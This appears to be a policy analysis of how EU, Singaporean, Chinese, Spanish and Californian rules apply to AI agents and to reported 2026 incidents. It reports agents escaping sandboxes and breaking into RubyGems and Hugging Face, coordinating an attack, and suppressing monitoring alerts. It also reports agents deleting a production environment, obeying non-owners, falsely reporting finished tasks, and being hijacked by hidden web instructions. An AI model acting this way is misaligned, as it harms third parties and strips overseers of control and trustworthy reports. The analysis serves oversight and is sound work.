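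The draft addresses part of this problem. The European Commission would assess connected systems as a whole if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and it expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. A provider could not avoid the high-risk category by having one agent extract qualifications, another compare them and a third compile the list. However, the linked actions must together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". An agent sold for general office work still has to go through the test in paragraph 12.

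The European Commission is among those who think the Act can deal with AI agents. In its published FAQ, it writes that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The high-risk requirements apply if the agent has a listed purpose, and the bans on harmful manipulation apply whatever its purpose. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards placing it in the top tier for general-purpose models. The Commission calls these views preliminary.

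This reply is correct about the definitions. A law can cover a hiring agent without using the word "agent", just as it can cover a spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants without using the word "spreadsheet". Article 25 and the rule on linked systems also give authorities a way to deal with an employer that sets up an agent to process applications every week, because somebody has chosen the purpose and there will be instructions and settings to prove it.

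The reply works less well for open-ended requests, where an authority would have to infer a purpose from the provider's general advertising or from a single instruction with no mention of ranking people. An agent falls within the Act because it is an AI system, but that does not determine whether it is high-risk. The duties for powerful models would not necessarily help either, since model S, at 3×10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold for the top tier.

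Annex III also omits many tasks that an agent can do badly. Suppose the company's office agent uses its administrator credentials to free disk space and deletes a customer's accounting records. The danger came from the permissions the customer had given the agent. Freeing disk space on an ordinary company's server is not a listed use, so better guidance on intended purpose would not make the agent high-risk.

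## Tiers of permission and autonomy for AI agents

The office agent could not have deleted the customer's accounting records without its administrator credentials. A newer kind of action tier would classify agents by what they are able and allowed to do. The classification would depend on factors such as an agent's tools, credentials and spending limit, the steps it can take without approval, how many people its actions affect and whether anyone can undo them.

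### Capability, access and permission

An agent's capability is what it could do if nothing stopped it, such as writing a command that wipes a database. Its access is what the surrounding computer systems let it do, given its tools and credentials. Its permission is what the person in charge has authorised. Engineers often call access settings "permissions", but access and permission can differ. The customer in the example wanted the agent to clear out unneeded files, but the credentials let it delete any file on the server.

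A customer might try to close that gap by telling the agent not to delete certain files. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such an instruction is not a security control, because the model may ignore it or an attacker may trick the model into ignoring it. They recommend restricting the agent's access instead. For example, an agent that summarises email only needs to read the inbox, so its connection to the mail server should not let it send or delete messages. Access is also easier for a regulator to check, because an inspector can look up which credentials an agent holds but can only estimate how reliably it follows instructions.

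The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their *action-space* and *autonomy*. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it. This is small if the agent works in a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot affect other systems, and larger if it can reach the organisation's databases or outside services. It also depends on whether the agent can only read data or can change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved.

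An agent's autonomy and the size of its action-space can differ. For example, an agent that searches a public library's catalogue all night without supervision has high autonomy but a small action-space. The action-space is hardest to define for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, because they don't need a separate tool for each task. Such an agent can do almost anything a person logged into the same account could.

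### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, based on a scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The table applies them to the invented company's agent, assuming that the customer has chosen to treat payments above $1,000 as critical.

| Level | What the human does | Reading an invoice | Paying $200 | Deleting a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
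| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over | Free | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | Free | Free | Needs approval |
| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the work afterwards | Free | Free | Free |

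The levels describe how a customer has set up an agent, and the customer can change that setup in minutes. The level can also differ between tasks, since the same agent might pay small bills freely but need approval for every deletion. A law that gave each agent a single level would have to specify whether the most or the least supervised task counts. The scale also doesn't measure how serious an agent's mistakes could be, because an agent at the fourth level might be sorting holiday photographs or running a payroll.

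An approval step may also achieve little in practice. People tend to trust an automated system too much after it has worked well for a while, which is called automation bias. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If a reviewer approves every payment within two seconds, an agent nominally at the second level is effectively operating at the fourth.

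### The action inventory

Nannini and colleagues offer a method for working out which EU laws apply to an agent. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects, rather than on its internal design. The provider therefore lists every external action the agent can perform, all the data it can reach or generate, every system it connects to and everyone whose rights it can affect. Then the provider asks four questions about each tool:

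- Does it process personal data? If so, the GDPR applies.
- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter, or a related service? That can bring in the Data Act, the EU's law on access to such products' data.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? The Digital Services Act may then apply.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine, finance or energy? Each has laws of its own.

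The combined answers for all the tools show which laws the provider has to examine. The inventory is part of a twelve-step procedure that also includes classifying the agent under the AI Act.

For the invented company's agent, the inventory might look like this:

| | Administrator credentials | Payment account |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Install updates, restart services, change user accounts, delete files | Pay invoices, issue refunds, transfer money |
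| Data flows | Staff files, customer records, mailboxes, system logs | Names, bank details, invoices, balances |
| Connected systems | Servers, cloud services, email | Bank, accounting software |
| Affected people | Employees, and customers whose records the business holds | Suppliers, employees and customers who are owed money |
| Laws likely to apply | GDPR; the ePrivacy Directive if the agent reads messages | GDPR; possibly the law on payment services |

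The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and limits how much of it an agent's logs can contain. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, so an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies can fall under both laws.

Further duties depend on how the company sells the agent and who buys it. If customers install it as software that connects to a network, the Cyber Resilience Act applies. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and its full requirements for products follow in December 2027. A version that runs only as a web service may fall outside the act. A bank that buys the agent has to manage it under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, and will pass some of those requirements on to the company by contract. If an electricity company uses the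 agent to run its network, rules on the cyber security of essential services apply, and the agent may also be high-risk under the AI Act.

For an ordinary business, though, the inventory produces no duty that directly caps what the agent may spend or delete. Raising its spending limit from $500 to $500,000 would not change any entry in the table. The method identifies the relevant laws well, but those laws mostly depend on the data, the product or the sector, so it does not sort agents by how much damage they could do. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in EU law. If an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, its provider may have to protect it against attackers, but no rule that applies before harm occurs requires the agent to be safe in normal operation.

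Permissions matter more once an agent is high-risk for some other reason. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Nannini and colleagues conclude that checking afterwards may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as payments or changes to a live database. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider has to build in a way to intervene beforehand, such as a confirmation step. They consider it too crude to require approval for every payment, because that treats a small routine bill like a large transfer that might breach sanctions.

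### What the AI Act requires of agents, and five gaps

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk, the agents that the AI Act covers most fully. The provider of such an agent has the same duties as the provider of any other high-risk system, including making it suitably accurate and secure. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, monitor the agent and suspend it if a serious risk appears. The Code of Practice calls for the model's developer to test how the model behaves with tools and inside larger systems.

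Few of these duties apply to an office agent built on model S, unless its provider markets it in a way that makes it high-risk. Even for the most fully covered agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find gaps in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

Performance is hard to certify because an agent may be good at one task and bad at the next. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in an office, Claude found suppliers and managed orders, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but accuracy can be measured only if there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities,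 so there may be no single correct decision. Accuracy is easier to judge for an agent that pays bills, since an auditor can usually check whether it paid the right supplier the right amount.

Misuse includes criminals deploying their own agents and attackers hijacking someone else's. In one case, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. The Act places its most specific duties against misuse on developers of models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk agents must guard against a list of attacks. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the list a poor fit for agents because it focuses on tampering at particular points and overlooks harm from a long series of innocent-looking actions. The list does seem to cover hidden instructions on a web page, because Article 15 includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

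On privacy, the Act relies on a data protection assessment that the deployer carries out before using a high-risk system. This works if the deployer can say in advance which data the system will use and why. A personal assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the user's health history with the clinic, but should not pass on bank details it saw while paying a bill. Because agents collect data as they work, an assessment made at the start can miss such transfers. The GDPR already requires organisations to review their assessments, so regulators could partly address this by insisting on frequent reviews.

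Gardhouse and colleagues use "equity" to cover both unequal access to agents and unfair decisions by them. Unequal access is a real concern, but the Act's provisions on it are mostly non-binding, and no method of classifying agents would do much to reduce it. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. This duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or insurance risks. A private employer that uses an agent to run its recruitment does not have to make this assessment, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

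Oversight may be the most serious of the five for agents with broad permissions. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". If an agent has already sent half of a batch of payments, stopping it may leave the accounts in disorder, and restarting it may pay some suppliers twice. Providers must specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put them in place. A provider that writes the approval steps into its instructions can reasonably argue that deployers do have this duty, because deployers of high-risk systems must follow those instructions.

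Deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment, but the Act gives them comparatively light duties. Gardhouse and colleagues call this concerning. A tier based on permissions would give more responsibility to the companies that grant them.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) proposes remedies that would not require a new law. The technical standards for high-risk systems, most of which are still unfinished, would address agents explicitly. The Commission's AI Office would explain which uses in agents a model's developer should foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with risks that arise only when agents interact.

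### Guidance from Singapore, China and Spain

Three governments or regulators published texts specifically about AI agents in the first half of 2026. None of the texts creates binding duties by itself, but at least two are backed by existing law.

Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, launched the IMDA framework in Davos on 22 January. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

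Under the framework, an organisation first assesses the risks of a particular deployment. According to Conventus Law, the factors in the first version include the sensitivity of the field and the data, links to external systems, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, its autonomy and the complexity of its task. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May after comments from more than 60 companies, adds the complexity of the system and the use of third-party products. The organisation then limits the agent's access to tools and data, decides which steps need human approval, tests the agent and releases it gradually.

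These facts are similar to those a permission tier would use, but IMDA does not combine them into a score or set a threshold for additional duties. An organisation whose agent can make irreversible payments knows it should take more care, but decides for itself how much.

On 8 May China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry together published a set of "implementation opinions" on how companies should develop and use AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The basic principles are that agents should remain safe and controllable, and that their development should be orderly, driven by innovation and led by practical applications (Shanghai Weekly Bulletin, 2026).

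Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the opinions important because Chinese regulation, which had concentrated on generative AI, model filings, content and data, now treats agents as a separate subject. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions" that prepare the ground for a policy framework. On that description, they set a direction for officials, and any binding rules for companies would have to come from existing law or later measures. A company could not determine from the principles alone whether its agent may pay a $5,000 invoice without approval.

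Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents on 18 February. It was the first data protection authority in the EU to do so, according to a summary of the guidance by Nannini and colleagues. The guidance interprets the GDPR and adds no new law, but the GDPR is binding and the AEPD enforces it. A company that ignores the guidance therefore takes a greater risk than one that ignores Singapore's framework.

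The AEPD holds that an organisation remains responsible for an agent's use of personal data however independently the agent works. An agent's memory should keep different users and purposes apart, hold data only for a limited time and allow deletion. The guidance also adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- input from sources that nobody has vetted;
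- access to sensitive data;
- the power to act on its own in ways that affect people.

The rule comes from computer security. The programmer Simon Willison had warned that if an agent has access to private data and a way to send it out, an attacker could steal that data by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Meta broadened the condition about sending data out to cover any change the agent makes to the outside world.

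This rule comes closest in the three texts to a working permission tier, because it gives a definite answer. The invented company's agent reads invoices from strangers, sees staff and customer records, and makes payments, so it has all three properties and needs human oversight. The writing assistant has at most two, because it takes no action of its own. The company could also split the agent in two, with one part reading invoices and the other paying only suppliers on a list that an employee has checked.

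The rule is much less useful against ordinary mistakes. An agent that frees disk space on an internal server may never read anything from outside. It would then have only two of the properties and satisfy the rule, but it could still delete the accounting records.

### When permissions change after release

A provider can assess only the agent it sells. A customer might buy an agent that reads invoices and connect it to a bank account a month later. Some agents can also find and connect to new tools while working, and the companies that run those tools generally have no duties under the AI Act. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but as Nannini and colleagues point out, a provider cannot already have signed one with a supplier that the agent finds while working.

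Testing every sequence of tool uses in advance is impractical, because an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* sequences. Ten tools and six steps allow a million, and an eleventh tool raises the total to almost 1.8 million. A provider can more easily work out the worst thing that each tool allows and limit access accordingly.

The main reply is to reassess an agent when its permissions change. The AI Act provides a basis for this in its concept of "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a provider has assessed a high-risk agent for payments of up to $10,000. A customer that raises the limit from $500 to $5,000 stays within that assessment, but one that raises it to $50,000 may not. If the change counts as a substantial modification,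 the customer takes on the provider's duties. The Act requires no such assessment for an agent that is not high-risk.

An agent's behaviour can also change even if nobody changes its settings, for example as it builds up a memory or starts combining tools in new ways. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set limit. IMDA also recommends a procedure for managing changes, because even small changes can have outsized effects in a complex system.

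Nannini and colleagues write that providers cannot currently put a high-risk agent on the EU market if nobody can trace changes in its behaviour. That claim was premature, because the requirements for the uses listed in Annex III will apply only from December 2027. Their argument will be stronger then, because a provider that cannot tell whether its agent has changed cannot show that it still complies.

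### Steps that add up and limits that fail

Limits on single actions can miss harm that builds up. An agent that needs approval only for payments above $1,000 could send a fraudster fifty payments of $900, costing the customer $45,000, without asking for approval. A daily total would catch this, and a limit for each recipient would catch it sooner. Such limits work less well when the harm is not something software can add up. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a financial or health adviser that an attacker has hijacked. Each of its answers seems helpful, but over many conversations it steers the user towards bad decisions. To do this, the agent needs only permission to talk to the user.

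Dividing work among several agents creates a similar problem. If one agent is allowed to read confidential files and another to send email, together they can leak a document that neither could leak alone. An assessor therefore has to consider the permissions of connected agents together.

Agents may also go beyond what their owners have authorised. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, agents with email, memory and direct control of a computer carried out destructive commands and obeyed people who were not their owners. Some reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A log that contains only an agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what the agent did.

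A useful log records which tool the agent used, what data it retrieved, who or what started the action, and what changed as a result. The record of what changed comes from the affected system. Nannini and colleagues judge that the common software for building agents does not yet produce records good enough for the AI Act. Detailed logs contain personal data, so a company has to keep enough to reconstruct a mistake without storing everything its staff and customers wrote.

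Logs mostly help after an agent has acted, so it is safer to issue a credential for one action at a time and withdraw it afterwards. An agent given the right to pay one invoice cannot use that right to empty the account. Doing this across hundreds of tools is difficult, and Nannini and colleagues report that no company sells a ready-made system for it.

Even strict access controls work only if the agent cannot break them, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents put that in doubt. An agent skilled at finding software flaws may gain access that nobody gave it, so a regulator needs to know something about an agent's capability to judge its permissions. A weak model given a few tools will probably use only those, but a strong one may need a sandbox that security specialists have tested.

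### Ranking actions across sectors

A law with permission tiers would have to decide which actions belong in the highest tier, but there is no agreed measure for comparing them. A $500 payment, the rejection of a job applicant and a change to a patient's prescription have no common unit. Reversibility is not a simple measure either. A company can restore a deleted file if it has a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a payment for a short time, but the disclosure of a confidential document cannot be undone. An agent that can only read data may therefore still cause permanent harm if it can pass on what it reads.

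Two incidents that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe show that the type of action is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Deleting a test environment might have involved much the same commands but inconvenienced only a few engineers. In February 2026 an agent running on the OpenClaw software wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Publishing text is routine for a marketing agent, and a tier based on money or deleted data would not have covered the harm to the volunteer.

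Nannini and colleagues suggest classifying actions in a hierarchy that runs from the field of work to the business process, the type of decision and the individual action. Each action inherits a level of risk from the categories above it, and software adjusts that level using current information, such as the size of a payment or the model's confidence. This could help a company decide when to involve a person. But someone has to assign the initial levels, and a bank and a hospital would have little reason to use the same ones.

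Lawmakers may not need a universal ranking, because sector regulators could write rules for the risks they already know. A financial regulator could require approval for an agent's payments above a set limit, and a health regulator could require a doctor to confirm every prescription. Sector rules would be least useful for general office agents, whose administrator credentials may give them access to payroll, medical leave records and customer accounts all at once.

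## Harmful conduct and reported incidents as the trigger

Sector regulators can write rules for the risks they know. A law can also attach duties to a specific harm that a model might cause in any sector. Laws that cover models based on their training compute often do this, because a compute figure does not describe any particular danger. California's SB 53, for example, covers developers based on compute but describes the danger as conduct by a model: helping someone make a weapon, attacking computers or escaping its developer's control. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and regulators had to work out which of these rules applied.

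### Catastrophic risk in California

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. It must also involve a model doing one of the following:

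- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk. Large developers must still explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk.

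SB 53's comparison with human crimes saves lawmakers from listing everything an agent might do wrong and avoids the problem that courts do not recognise criminal intent in software. But theft usually depends on what the person believed. Someone who takes money they honestly believe is theirs is not normally a thief, and SB 53 does not explain what a court should assume the hypothetical human believed. Cyberattacks count without this comparison, but the statute does not define "cyberattack".

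The size condition excludes even some very large losses, such as an unsupervised agent's theft of $900 million from a bank. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 600 businesses, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the thefts would meet the condition only if a court regarded them as a single incident. The human oversight condition excludes a cyberattack in which a gang closely directs an agent, because humans are supervising it. Criminal law already applies to the gang, but SB 53 would not require the developer to plan for this danger.

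The definition also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What developers must report, and when

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same term but defines it more broadly, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

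| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters or steals them | Only if death or bodily injury results | Covered |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Covered | Covered |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if death or bodily injury results | Covered |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it | Same conditions |

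In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office does not have to review those reports.

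The injury conditions were a concession. According to the California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters until somebody is hurt, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, under which property damage is enough, but that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and does not add to what the company must report.

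The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury conditions. It would also count a model's help with a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk if the help was not publicly available and could lead to a disaster of the same size. The bill could therefore cover the gang that directs an agent closely. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

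SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services any power to stop a model after an incident is reported, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The restriction could last 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a renewable 90 days on a full finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A reported incident would not be enough by itself for an order, because the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of a disaster with at least 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

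### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. A serious incident triggers the duty to report, but only for providers whose models fall in this capability tier. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

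DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3. An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

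A single death meets the definition, which sets no minimum amount of damage. A leak of personal data might also count, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and companies have complained that they cannot build reporting procedures around them. The definition refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. This difference should not matter much for agents, which are systems even if nobody sells them.

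Under this definition, a break-in that causes no serious harm is not a serious incident. The Code of Practice goes somewhat further. Its signatories have committed to report cyber incidents, reassess risks after serious incidents and introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

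### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. Independent security researchers revealed the incident in September and reported that the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI could not confirm this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

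In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, but the break-in would be a cyberattack in either case.

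Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

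Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. Soares reports that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

| Incident | How the models reached outside systems | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Got out of a test environment | Outside researchers | None |
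| Hugging Face, July | Escaped from an isolated test | OpenAI's announcement | Yes |
| Anthropic's four cases | Configuration error gave them internet access | Anthropic's disclosures | Unconfirmed |
| Google's case | Went online during a test | Google's statement | Unconfirmed |

How a model got out can affect which definition the incident meets. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* distinguishes the escape at Hugging Face from cases in which an outside evaluator, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models internet access. It adds that in each case the models did things their developers did not want, some of which would probably be federal crimes if a human did them. SB 53's wording on cyberattacks does not require an escape. "Loss of control" is harder to apply to a model that carries out its assigned task against the wrong target, because its developer may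 still be able to switch it off.

A few cases from three large developers cannot show how often agents misbehave, or whether OpenAI's agents do so more than those of a competitor that checks less closely. All three companies almost certainly train models above the EU and American compute thresholds, so the incidents don't show whether those thresholds miss dangerous models from small developers. All the known cases concern computer security, and none is known to have caused an injury, so they don't test the provisions on weapons and deaths.

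### Why SB 53 did not require a report

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The break-in fell outside the law because nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The model's status did not exclude it, since SB 53 applies from the start of training. The same reasoning applies to RubyGems and to the cases at Anthropic and Google.

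The deception category comes closest to covering these events, because it requires no injury. However, an agent that escapes a sandbox through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, and Anthropic found no concealment in its cases. A later discovery at OpenAI fits the definition better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's duty to tell the state would depend on whether the agents had used deception and whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and the state may never learn of an incident that the developer decides not to report.

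OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the request in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The simplest amendment would be to require developers to report a loss of control even when it injures no one, as the FRONTIER Act does. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The current law may not have required it to report any of these incidents, but the amended law might have required it to report them all. Some were probably trivial, and officials who receive many trivial reports can overlook a serious one. But developers learn about weak safeguards from incidents that do little damage,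 and regulators can't learn from those incidents if they receive reports only when people are injured or killed.

A wider definition would not help if the developer failed to notice the incident. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. The RubyGems incident became public about four months after it happened. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly may get more time to report than one that monitors them well.

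### The European response

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents.

It is harder to tell whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported. Euractiv reported on 18 September that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both describe the report as required, but Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Serious harm to property is difficult to identify if the agents only gathered public information. The case for a report is stronger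 if they caused the four-day suspension and the clean-up, and OpenAI's commitment under the Code to report cyber incidents strengthens it further. The company also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. These allow it to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer an information request can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

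The Commission sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The requests asked providers how they protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there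 had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A regulator that relied only on incident reports would have had no formal notice of the RubyGems incident. The power to demand information partly makes up for that, because the Commission can ask about events that a company considered too minor to report. But the Commission must first know enough to ask, and in this case that information came from outside researchers.

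### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Neither law sets a minimum level of compute, revenue or deaths.

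These laws apply to the company's conduct rather than the model's. The state argues in its complaint that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. If the state proves these claims, it will not have to show that an agent acted with intent.

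The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control after publicly disclosing only 27, Xinhua reports. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. The reply does not address the allegation of misleading statements, which concerns OpenAI's own promises. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

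Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained and surrender of the resulting profits. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

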